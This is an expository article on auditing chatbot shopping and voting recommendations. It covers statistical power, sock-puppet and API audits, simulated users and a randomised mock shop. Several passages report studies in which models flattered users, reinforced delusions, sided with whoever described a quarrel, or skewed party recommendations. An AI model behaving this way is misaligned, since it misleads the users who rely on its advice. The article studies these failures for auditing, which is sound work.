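The same claim can be true with *d* fixed and false on average. For example, Search Engine Land reported OpenAI's 2025 statement that ChatGPT did not re-rank merchants by price. If an outside data provider had already sorted its list by price, the cheapest shop would have come first and the statement would still have been true. Similarly, if payment caused the assistant to fetch a brand's page more often, the brand would appear in more answers even if the model treated every fetched page impartially. Shoppers experience the average, so an auditor should normally let retrieval vary.

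### Four kinds of claim

A stated criterion is a restriction on *P*. If it is true, some patterns of answers cannot occur in the long run. How much it rules out depends on its wording.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it says about *P* | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Payment makes no difference | *P* is the same whatever anyone pays | A reliable difference between answers with and without payment |
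| Direction | Cheaper ranks higher, other things equal | A lower price raises the chance of a high place | Price cuts that have no effect or the opposite one |
| Completeness | Only these factors count | Nothing outside the list changes *P* | One unlisted factor that changes *P* |
| Too vague to refute | We show what is relevant | Nothing, until someone defines "relevant" | Nothing |

To test an invariance claim, an auditor needs to know how much answers differ when nothing has changed. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) shows how to do this for invented user personas. The researchers asked each question ten times per persona and measured how far the recommended brands overlapped between two halves of the same persona's answers. They then compared this with the overlap between different personas, and only the shortfall counts as an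 effect. (An auditor who copies the method should use equally large sets on both sides. The paper compares sets from five runs within a persona but from ten runs between personas, and larger sets usually overlap more, which can hide an effect.)

Invariance also covers a brand's position and description, as well as how often it appears. A paying brand could move to first place or get a warmer description without appearing more often. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore argues for comparing the whole distribution of answers.

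The difficulty in testing a direction claim is keeping other things equal. Cheap espresso machines often come from lesser-known brands, so comparing cheap machines with expensive ones mixes the effect of price with the effect of brand recognition. OpenAI's statement that a $30 budget makes ChatGPT focus more on price is also a direction claim, but it concerns a change in the weight of price. To test it, an auditor would need four groups of answers, one for each combination of a low or high price and a question with or without a budget. The results would support the claim if, for example, cutting a machine's price from 280 to 220 euros raised its share of answers by 20 points when the user typed "under 300 euros", but by 5 points when the user gave no limit. Both prices have to be below the limit, because otherwise the test only shows whether ChatGPT obeys the limit.

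A vague claim can survive any test because the company can say afterwards that it meant something else. An auditor could define "quality" as the average rating on three review sites and find that it has no effect on ChatGPT's merchant list. OpenAI could reply that it meant reliable delivery, and the test would have refuted only the auditor's definition. To make the claim testable, OpenAI would have to commit to a definition before the test. Testable and untestable claims can also appear in the same paragraph. OpenAI writes that ads do not influence answers, which a test could refute, but the next sentence says that answers are optimised for what is "most helpful to you", which is too vague to refute.

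### Why completeness is the hardest to establish

OpenAI does not claim that its open-ended list of merchant factors is complete. EU law requires completeness only for the main parameters. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020), these can include randomness and personalisation, so an honest list for a chatbot may have to include randomness. If an unlisted factor affects recommendations more than a listed one does, an auditor has a good argument that the company has omitted a main parameter.

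If a list of criteria is fully complete, changing anything not on the list should leave the recommendation unchanged. An auditor could test delivery time, colour and country of manufacture and still miss the commission rate, which outsiders can't see or vary. Some factors may also matter only in combination, such as a commission that decides between two otherwise equal machines. Testing every combination of just twenty yes-or-no factors would require 1,048,576 cases.

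Randomness also makes unlisted factors harder to detect. If a price-comparison site always sorts the same way, and the order changes even once while all the listed factors stay the same, something unlisted must have changed. A chatbot gives different answers to the same inputs anyway, so a hidden factor that varies from one answer to the next looks just like chance. To tell the two apart, someone would have to rerun the system with the same random numbers, which users of the consumer interface cannot do.

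### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a brand appears in 30% of answers, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 40% when the brand pays. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if payment makes no difference (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of independent answers needed in each group is

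$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ is 0.30, $p_2$ is 0.40 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.35. The result is 356.

Because the square of the difference is in the denominator, small effects take many more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% would take about 8,400 answers per group. The claim about budgets also needs more answers, about four times as many in total for the same precision, because the auditor has to estimate a difference between two differences. Auditors seldom know the size of the effect in advance. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) solves this problem for privacy tests by determining during the test when there are enough data. The auditor needs a procedure designed for this, because checking an ordinary test every day and stopping at the first significant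 result produces too many false alarms.

Sielinski's data show roughly what differences 200 questions can detect. On the topic of running gear, the review site Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations in OpenAI's search tool (95% interval 5.5–12.5%), and Runner's World received about 6% (4–8%). A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of 3.5 points with a margin of error of about 4, so Sielinski is right that the sample could not separate the two sites, though the overlap between the intervals would not be enough to show this.

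All of this assumes independent answers, and repeated answers to one question are not independent. If a brand appears once in reply to "which espresso machine for a tiny kitchen?", it is more likely to appear the next time. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. With *m* answers per question, the sample has to grow by the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

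$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With three answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The auditor therefore needs 2 × 356 = 712 answers per group, which takes 238 questions. The results for other numbers of answers per question are below, with the number of questions rounded up.

| Answers per question | Design effect | Questions per group | Answers per group |
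|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 3 | 2 | 238 | 714 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 196 | 1,960 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 182 | 9,100 |

Asking new questions adds much more information than repeating the same ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one question can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent answers, which is two here. In *Who Gets Named*, a study of whether assistants name individual estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, Żatuchin (2026) measured a ρ of 0.258. That is lower than the 0.5 here, but each question had 20 answers, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

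Some repeats are still necessary, because one answer per question cannot show whether answers differ because of the question or by chance. A pilot can determine how many. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) calculates the number of runs needed to tell questions apart reliably as four times the variance within questions divided by the variance between them. When the two variances are equal, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, this gives four runs. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the method, withdrew them after finding that they rested on synthetic data. In the corrected version, one or two runs are enough for a set of 250 varied questions, but the data for five versions of one question about gifts are too uncertain to support any specific number.

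The auditor can use far fewer questions by asking the same ones in both groups, because differences between questions then largely cancel out. If payment raised the brand's chances equally for every question, about 60 questions, each asked three times with payment and three times without, would be enough instead of 238 per group. The effect will probably vary from question to question, so the number needed usually lies between 60 and 238.

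The formulas also rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on it can fail in small or clustered samples, so an auditor should not ask five questions 150 times each and rely on the design effect to correct the interval.

### What breaks the calculation

A model update during the audit can look like an effect of payment. If the auditor collects all the unpaid answers in one week and the paid ones in the next, the model version may change along with the payment. Mixing both conditions in random order keeps the comparison fair, although the result is then an average over two versions and may not describe either. Companies can also change the surrounding software without renaming the model, so a constant version name doesn't guarantee that the system stayed the same. *The Dice Roll Method* therefore tests whether the first and second halves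 of the data differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If that test keeps finding differences, something other than payment is affecting the results.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, found that the sources cited in repeated answers overlapped about as little within a day as from one day to the next, which suggests that most of the short-term variation is chance. But comparing neighbouring days can miss a slow change, such as a brand gaining half a point a day, which adds up to 15 points over a month.

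The retrieved data can change even if the model doesn't. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT's shopping results drew more of their products from sources connected to merchant feeds, and that the visibility of individual stores had also changed. To account for changing pages, Sielinski collected some samples at ten-minute intervals and compared checksums, short codes that change when a page's content does. The cited pages had mostly stayed the same, so the variation came from the assistants.

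The choice of questions limits what an audit can show. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between an AI's performance on a fixed list of benchmark questions and its performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a claim about the fixed list, the only sampling error comes from random variation in the answers to each question, and more repeats reduce it. For a claim about what shoppers in Spain see, the questions are also a sample, so the design effect applies. A larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from real chats, whose users lean towards people interested in technology, while Sielinski had ChatGPT write the questions.

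Questions can also cluster by topic. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a correlation of less than 0.04 within subject areas produced a design effect of 31.5, because each area contained about 859 questions.

Testing many brands at once produces false alarms. With 50 brands and a 5% significance level, an auditor should expect two or three apparent effects even if payment has no effect, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The resulting 0.1% level per brand raises the number of independent answers needed from 356 to 776. Naming the one brand of interest before collecting any data requires fewer answers.

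Finally, testing the claim requires counting brands, and the count can be badly wrong. In one dataset used in *The Dice Roll Method*, the software counted the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because it matched the letters inside other words. The corrected count was 437. The opposite error is to count one product as several. For example, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' comparison treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different phones.

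Missed names also make real effects look smaller. The detector in *Who Gets Named* found about 62% of the people it should have. If software missed 40% of a brand's mentions, a rise from 30% to 40% would look like a rise from 18% to 24%, and the auditor would need about twice as many answers to detect it. Worse, the error may differ between the groups. OpenAI says merchants use varying titles for the same product and that ChatGPT may simplify them. If paid listings came with a standard title that the software recognises more easily, payment would seem to increase recommendations even if the product appeared equally often with or without it.

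### What a null result shows

Suppose the audit with 238 questions per group finds the brand in 30% of unpaid answers and 31% of paid ones. The difference is not significant, and its 95% interval of about −6 to +8 points makes a 10-point rise implausible but a five-point rise still quite possible. For this reason, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI coding tools, reports the smallest effect its design would detect with 80% power. An audit with 50 questions per group, each asked three times, could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached about 52%, so a company could pass many such audits even if payment had a considerable effect.

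To support a claim of no difference, the auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then test whether the true difference is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its bounds beforehand. If the auditor tolerates two points in either direction, the design with three answers per question needs about 18,000 answers per group, even if payment has no effect.

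An average can also hide a strong effect on a few questions. If payment raised the brand's share by 60 points on only 1% of questions, the average would rise by 0.6 points. A sample of 238 questions would probably include two or three affected questions, but there is a 9% chance that it would include none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the same problem in tests that try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a model produces harm either once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000. Finding no harm in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Kaur recommends using tests that distinguish more sharply between the two hypotheses rather than just running more prompts. An advertising audit would therefore concentrate on brands with active campaigns and the questions they are most likely to target.

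A null result is also uninformative if the payment never reached the system under test. When OpenAI began testing ads, only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans could see them. An audit of logged-out sessions at that time would have compared two groups without ads and found no difference. Auditors can at least check their own procedure by using the API to write a system prompt that favours one brand, then seeing whether their software detects the rise in recommendations for it. If it doesn't, they have no reason to trust its null results.

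## Simulated users and the consumer interface

Once an auditor has decided which claim to test and how many answers to collect, the most direct way to collect them is to pose as a customer. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers invent users, usually simulate them with automated browsers, and record what the system shows each one. The company doesn't have to cooperate and may not notice.

Christian Sandvig and colleagues described the method in a 2014 paper on detecting discrimination by internet platforms. It resembles older field tests of housing discrimination, in which two testers who differ only in one trait, such as race, ask about the same flat. Haroon and colleagues later gave simulated YouTube users left-wing or right-wing viewing histories and tracked what the site recommended next, and Boeker and Urman ran scripted accounts on TikTok. Hu and colleagues audited the AI-written answers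 that Google shows for questions about baby care and pregnancy.

### How the audit works

The September 2026 audit of shopping advice, by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at the universities of Maastricht, Utrecht and Zurich, shows what each step involves in practice.

The researchers first built a user profile, which is whatever the system can learn about a user before they ask a question, such as an account, cookies or earlier conversations. They kept the profile as empty as possible by asking ChatGPT or Gemini each question in a fresh browser, logged out and with optional cookies refused. An auditor who wants to test personalisation would build several profiles that differ in only one respect.

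Websites use a visitor's IP address to estimate their country, so a program running in an American data centre could easily get American shops and dollar prices. The team therefore sent its requests through household internet connections in the Netherlands. For the two chatbots, it also set the browser language to English (Netherlands) and the clock to Amsterdam time.

The team found 2,528 requests for commercial advice in two public collections of real chats and kept 117 broad questions about physical products. These questions were typically eight words long, and the team submitted them with their original spelling mistakes. The software sent every question in three rounds, in a new random order each time, so repeats of a question were usually about two hours apart. Each time ChatGPT or Gemini answered on its website, the software sent the same question to the matching API, typically within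 a fifth of a second.

The next step is to capture the answers. A screenshot records what a user would see. The network traffic (the data that the browser and the company's servers exchange) contains more, including search activity and the data behind ChatGPT's product displays.

A language model then did most of the coding, which meant turning the answers into data that could be counted. It recorded which products each answer named, whether the answer called one of them the best, and whether it expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick would be..."). The team checked the model against human labels for 90 answers, using a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model scored 0.88 on the list of products and 0.78 on first-person preferences. It scored only 0.08 on whether an answer was an unranked list, so the team left that property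 out of the results.

Only then can the researchers compare systems, repeats and access routes.

### ChatGPT's picks change from one answer to the next

The audit covered five conditions: ChatGPT's website and API, Gemini's website and API, and Google's AI Overviews. Each of 117 questions was asked three times per condition, for a total of 1,755 requests, which produced 1,536 answers. Nearly all the missing answers were from Google, where the software recovered an AI Overview in only 134 of 351 searches.

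| | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Product overlap between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |

The first three rows cover answers that recommended a product or brand. The last row is the Jaccard overlap, the number of products two answers share divided by the number of distinct products across the two answers. If two answers each name five espresso machines, an overlap of 0.178 means they share about one and a half machines, 0.287 just over two, and 0.421 three. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because different names for the same product were counted as different products.

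ChatGPT's advice therefore sounded the most personal but was the least repeatable. A shopper who reads "my pick" will probably assume that the same question would get the same pick an hour later. The overlap between answers doesn't quite disprove this, because it counts every product equally. ChatGPT could have kept the same favourite each time and changed only the alternatives. An auditor would have to compare the favourites separately to find out.

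The variation also limits comparisons between companies. ChatGPT's product lists overlapped with each other about as little as they did with those in AI Overviews. If someone asks ChatGPT and Google the same question once and gets different phones, that is very weak evidence that the two systems tend to recommend different phones. The tone of the answers is much easier to compare. ChatGPT's three answers differed in whether they expressed a first-person preference on only 21% of questions, which is small compared with the gap between 79% and 7%.

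These results come from broad questions about physical products, asked mostly in English from one country. The team excluded very specific requests and anything tied to a place, so there is no direct evidence here on hotels or bank accounts. A question with tight requirements, such as a machine less than 20 centimetres wide, might well produce more stable answers because fewer products qualify.

### Displayed sources and retrieved sources

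ChatGPT and Gemini each showed sources with about 79% of their answers, typically from three websites. For the same question in the same round, the two chatbots shared an average of 5.4% of these sites, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT most often showed the review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide. Reddit appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews that had sources, and YouTube in 30%.

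Repeating a question also brought up new sources. In ChatGPT, the researchers found an average of 2.65 sites per question after one request and 5.56 after three. A brand that checked only one answer to find out which sites matter would have missed more than half of the sites found in three.

ChatGPT's API reports both the pages that its web search returned and the pages that the answer cites. On average, the search returned 37.38 pages and the answer cited 3.22. A blogger's paid review could be among the roughly 34 pages that the user never sees, and an auditor who reads only the citations would miss it.

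The API's longer list doesn't solve this problem, because a returned page may have had no effect on the text. Citations don't prove influence either, because the model may have selected a machine first and then cited a page that supports the choice. To establish influence, an auditor has to remove or change a page and see whether the recommendation changes.

The ratio of 37 to 3 also applies only to ChatGPT's API. Gemini's API returns the sources it links to the answer, but no separate list of everything its search found. AI Overviews shows sources in two places, with an average of 5.83 pages cited in the text and 7.17 listed in a side panel. An auditor has to decide which set counts as "the sources" before making comparisons.

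Commercial ties also make audit results harder to interpret. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit's data, and that OpenAI has a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer. A sock-puppet audit can count how often a partner's pages appear, but it can't show that the agreement is the reason. Shoppers often ask about phones on Reddit, so a search engine might display Reddit pages anyway.

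### An API audit measures a different product

Researchers like the API because it is cheap, fast and easy to control. If it gave the same recommendations as the website, they would not need to automate browsers. The shopping audit used paired requests to test whether it does. The table shows the average overlap in displayed sites.

| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the website | 26.0% | 29.8% |
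| Two from the API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| One from each | 12.0% | 14.8% |

If the website and the API drew their sources from the same distribution, all three rows would be about equal. The bottom row is far lower, so random variation can't be the whole explanation. Timing can't explain the gap either, because the researchers sent the paired requests almost together and the repeats hours apart, which should if anything have raised the bottom row.

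The differences also follow a pattern. ChatGPT's API displayed manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com and asus.com more often, while its website displayed more technology publishers. For Gemini, YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear through the API, and Reddit 29 points. Imagine an auditor who wants to know whether ChatGPT relies on independent reviewers or on the companies that make the products. The API would make ChatGPT look more dependent on manufacturers than the website does. (The team used a language model to sort the sites into types and checked only a sample by hand, so the exact percentages for each type are less reliable than those for single sites.)

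The audit can't determine what causes the gap. It used API models that seemed to match the websites, but for ChatGPT the only evidence was the chatbot's own statement of which model it was. The website might use a different model, search tool or system prompt from the API.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) at Stanford removed one of these possibilities by turning off web search where they could and telling Gemini not to use it. They gave seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini identical questions from nine standard tests, five times each, through the website and the API. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the requests within seconds of each other. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, where repeated answers were also slightly more consistent. Web search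 therefore can't be the only difference between a chatbot and its API.

Some of the gaps were much larger than the average. One test measures how readily a model sides with whoever is describing a quarrel, even when the roles are reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on it through the website than through the API. Similarly, a shopper who writes "I'm leaning towards this machine, good choice?" might get more agreement from the app than an API audit would predict, though the study didn't include questions about products.

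The researchers also tried to make the API behave like the website by adding system prompts that people had published as the chatbots' own. This brought the consistency of the answers close to the website's, but the average absolute gap in scores fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight trials. The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so more accurate copies might work better, but an outside auditor has no way of knowing when a copy is accurate enough.

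Auditors can't apply one fixed correction to API results to estimate how a model behaves on its consumer website, because even the direction of the gap can differ between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the ChatGPT website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website was worse.

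OpenAI's documentation described the two API versions in this study as suitable for evaluating the models used in ChatGPT. One of them reversed its behaviour within two months while keeping the same name. An auditor would therefore have to test a company's assurance that an API version matches its chatbot, and repeat the test after each update.

API audits are still useful. If a shop builds its assistant on the API, the API is much closer to what its customers use, although the shop's own system prompt and product data also matter. Auditors can also use the API to test whether a model can show a certain bias, such as a preference for well-known brands when everything else is equal. But to make claims about what ChatGPT recommends to the public, auditors need to collect answers from its consumer interface.

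### Voters whose best match was known

Audits of shopping recommendations rarely have a single right answer to check against. When ChatGPT names different espresso machines in two replies, both may be good choices. Consistency also doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations, because a chatbot that recommended the same bad machine every time would score perfectly.

Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with two online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). A voting aid asks people for their views on a list of political statements and compares their answers with the parties' positions. The authority used the aids to build simulated voters, so it knew in advance which party matched each voter best.

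Chatbots used as voting aids put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. PVV came first in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The article names ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the popular chatbots compared. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that four smaller parties, BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, hardly ever came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs perfectly.

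Because each simulated voter had a known matching party, the 56% can be compared with how often the two parties should have come first. Without known matches, frequent recommendations of PVV, which had won the previous election, could have meant only that many users held PVV views. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated voters were spread evenly over ten parties. Two parties should then have come first 20% of the time. If they came first 56% of the time, at least 36% of all recommendations were wrong, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

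A perfect match also avoids the usual argument about weights. Let $a_{pk}$ be 1 if the voter and party *p* agree on statement *k*, and 0 if they don't. Let $w_k$, which can't be negative, be how much the voter cares about that statement. The party's score is

$$m_p = \sum_k w_k a_{pk}.$$

A party that agrees with the voter on every statement gets the sum of all the weights, and no party can get more. Putting more weight on immigration or housing therefore can't justify the chatbot's choice of a different party. Another party could tie only if it disagreed with the voter solely on statements the voter doesn't care about. With espresso machines, by contrast, the best choice usually depends on the weights.

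The test depends on the voting aids. If an aid misstates a party's position, the authority would count a correct recommendation as an error. People also choose parties for reasons that no list of statements covers, such as trust in a candidate. But occasional mistakes of this kind would hardly explain why several parties almost never came first.

The results do not show why the chatbots failed. A plausible guess is that they were trained on far more text about the best-known party on each side. The authority did not need to know the cause to warn voters against using chatbots for advice.

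A later Danish study by Stephanie Brandl and colleagues used a candidate test that the news outlet Altinget had published for the 2022 Danish election. All the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties, with a general lean that the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes as centrist or left of centre. In the Dutch test, by contrast, a far-right party was the most frequent recommendation, so the two results together don't suggest that chatbots always push voters to the left. The university writes that the team tested "the models behind" ChatGPT and Gemini. If that means the API, the results may not carry over to the apps that Danish voters use.

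An auditor could copy the Dutch design for products by writing requirements that only one espresso machine on the market meets, but would need to know the whole market. This is harder than knowing a country's political parties, which appear on a short, official list, because new machines come out all the time and a shop may sell one that the auditor has never heard of. It is therefore easiest to make sure that each test has a known answer when the auditor also chooses which products are on offer.

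### AI agents as simulated users

Most simulated users so far have asked one question and stopped, or followed a fixed script, whereas real shoppers react to what they read. In the shopping audit, 82% of ChatGPT's recommendations and 94% of Gemini's came with a question for the user, such as what their budget was, but the simulated shopper never replied. The audit therefore measured only opening answers, but the recommendation a shopper acts on may come two or three messages later.

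A language model can play a user who reacts to posts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried this on the social network X. They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US presidential election of November 2024. Each account used one of 14 personas, which they built from census data and a survey of political types. GPT-4o received the persona's description with every post and decided whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

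The design deals with a weakness of older sock puppets. If a script makes the "older" account behave differently from the "younger" one, nobody can tell whether the platform responded to the age or to the behaviour. Here all 80 accounts of a persona used the same instructions. Twenty served as the baseline, and three other groups of 20 each had one visible signal changed: the birth date, a display name that suggests a gender, or the location of the internet address. In symbols, the researchers estimated

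$$\Delta_\pi = E[Y \mid s_1, \pi] - E[Y \mid s_0, \pi],$$

where *Y* is a property of the posts shown, such as the share that are toxic, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are two values of the signal, and $\pi$ is the rule by which the account behaves. Because $\pi$ is the same on both sides, the difference comes from the signal, either directly or through the different posts that the account then reacts to.

The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. Toxic posts made up about 5.4% of X's algorithmic feed, 39% more than their 3.9% share of the chronological feed. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the algorithmic feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from people the account doesn't follow, so these figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

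The results for age, gender and location are more useful to someone planning a chatbot audit. Averaged over all personas, no effect survived the correction for multiple tests. But when the researchers let the effects differ by persona, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect for all six properties they measured. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Changing the same signal raised the share of a given kind of post for some personas and lowered it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. If ChatGPT showed more expensive espresso machines to some older users and cheaper ones to others, an audit that only compared the averages for older and younger users would find no difference.

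Each of those 252 effects rests on a comparison between groups of 20 accounts, and the paper rightly treats the results for single personas as exploratory. It also acknowledges that GPT-4o may not react to posts as a human would. This limitation matters more for the size of the toxic-post effect, because the accounts' likes and follows helped to shape their feeds, than for the comparison between signals, where a bias that adds the same amount to both groups cancels out.

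A conversation with a chatbot is harder to keep constant than a series of likes on X. Two simulated users with the same instructions will write different second messages if the chatbot's first answers differ. By the tenth message, one may be asking about coffee grinders and the other about capsule machines. The researcher can still compare the final recommendations, but has to treat each conversation as one observation, however many messages it contains. Kirgis and colleagues worked this way, using the language model Kimi K2 as the simulated user. Their results also show why timing matters, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation.

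AI can also help human auditors decide what to ask. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 71 people tested shopping assistants. AI support raised the share of attempts that provoked a failure from 4.0% to 14.2%, but participants often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with few changes.

### New accounts, terms of service and blocked browsers

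None of the simulated users in these studies had a real history. The shopping audit used logged-out browsers. The Stanford researchers opened new paid accounts and switched off memory, and Kirgis's team used ChatGPT's temporary chats. The X accounts were also new, and the platform may give more weight to a stated age when it has little other information about a user. The lack of history makes the comparisons cleaner, but memory may change the recommendations for a customer who has talked to ChatGPT for two years. Researchers can invent a history for an account, but they have to guess what real histories contain.

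Companies' terms of service may also forbid automated browsing, even for research. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cite a 2018 US court decision in a case that Sandvig brought. That case concerned prosecution under a computer-crime law, so the decision does not require companies to tolerate simulated users' accounts, and it does not protect a team in Maastricht.

Even with legal cover, the researchers have to avoid looking like bots. The X accounts paused between actions as a human would and used internet addresses that matched their supposed homes. X still locked some of them, and the team wrote software to recover them by email. The shopping audit used a modified browser tool that is harder for websites to block. Spammers would take much the same precautions, so it is difficult for a company to block them while admitting auditors. Auditors also can't rule out that a site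 gives different answers when it detects an automated browser.

Staying within usage limits slows an audit. Wang and colleagues capped their collection at 150 questions per three hours and waited two hours whenever they hit a company's limit. At that pace, an audit with 714 answers in each of two groups takes a little over a day. An audit trying to show that payment makes no difference, with about 18,000 answers per group, takes 30 days without a break, and the company may well update the model in the meantime. Using more accounts would shorten this but would be more likely to attract attention.

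The alternative to automated browsing is to copy messages by hand. For the conversations on the ChatGPT website, Kirgis's research assistants copied every message from one window to the other. Even 28 conversations required them to copy 560 replies.

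## Randomised experiments on the products offered

An auditor who only collects ChatGPT's recommendations can't easily separate the effect of an espresso machine's price from that of its brand. To separate them, the auditor can build a mock shop, change prices, reviews and other details at random, and record what the AI model chooses each time. Because prices are random, a cheap machine is no more likely than the others to have a famous name, so if the model chooses machines more often over many trials when their price is low, price must be the cause.

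Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shop of this kind called ACES. They mostly gave the AI agents no criteria, so the choices show which criteria each model uses when the user gives none.

### How the mock shop works

The shop sells eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page shows eight products of one kind in two rows of four, with details from real Amazon listings. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and a request to choose, say, a good fitness watch for someone with no particular requirements. It must put one product in the cart and can't open product pages or read reviews.

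For each kind of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. In every version they made these changes:

- They shuffled the positions of the eight products.
- They multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between 0.55 and 1.8.
- They moved each rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars.
- They multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor, usually between 0.14 and 7.
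- They put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the rest, and a tag warning of low stock on a product with neither.

This produced 4,000 pages. The main analysis covers Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each.

### From choices to weights

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a statistical model that Daniel McFadden published in 1974. It estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers a product's chance of being chosen. Product *j* on page *i* has a utility, which works like a hidden score:

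$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}} \beta_{\text{tag}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}=1\} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{reviews}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The $x_{ij}$ record the product's row and column. Each tag adds its own coefficient if the product has it. The term $\theta_j$ covers whatever stays the same from page to page, such as the product's name and picture, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random. If $V_{ij}$ is the utility without the random part, and the random part follows a standard type I extreme value distribution, the probability that the agent chooses product *j* is

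$$P(j \text{ chosen on page } i) = \frac{\exp(V_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} \exp(V_{ik})}.$$

Software then finds the coefficients that make the recorded choices most likely. These coefficients can be used to calculate a weighted score like a price-comparison site's, but the language model may not calculate any such score itself. They only summarise how its choices varied with the changes to the products.

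A coefficient of β means that a product's odds of being chosen change by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. For Gemini, the coefficient for the "Overall Pick" tag is 1.897, so the tag multiplies the odds by $e^{1.897}$, or about 6.67. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag raises those odds to 0.741, a probability of 0.741 / 1.741, or 42.6%.

### Position and labels matter

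The table gives the estimates from early August 2025. The position coefficients compare the top row with the bottom row, and the first three columns with the fourth.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
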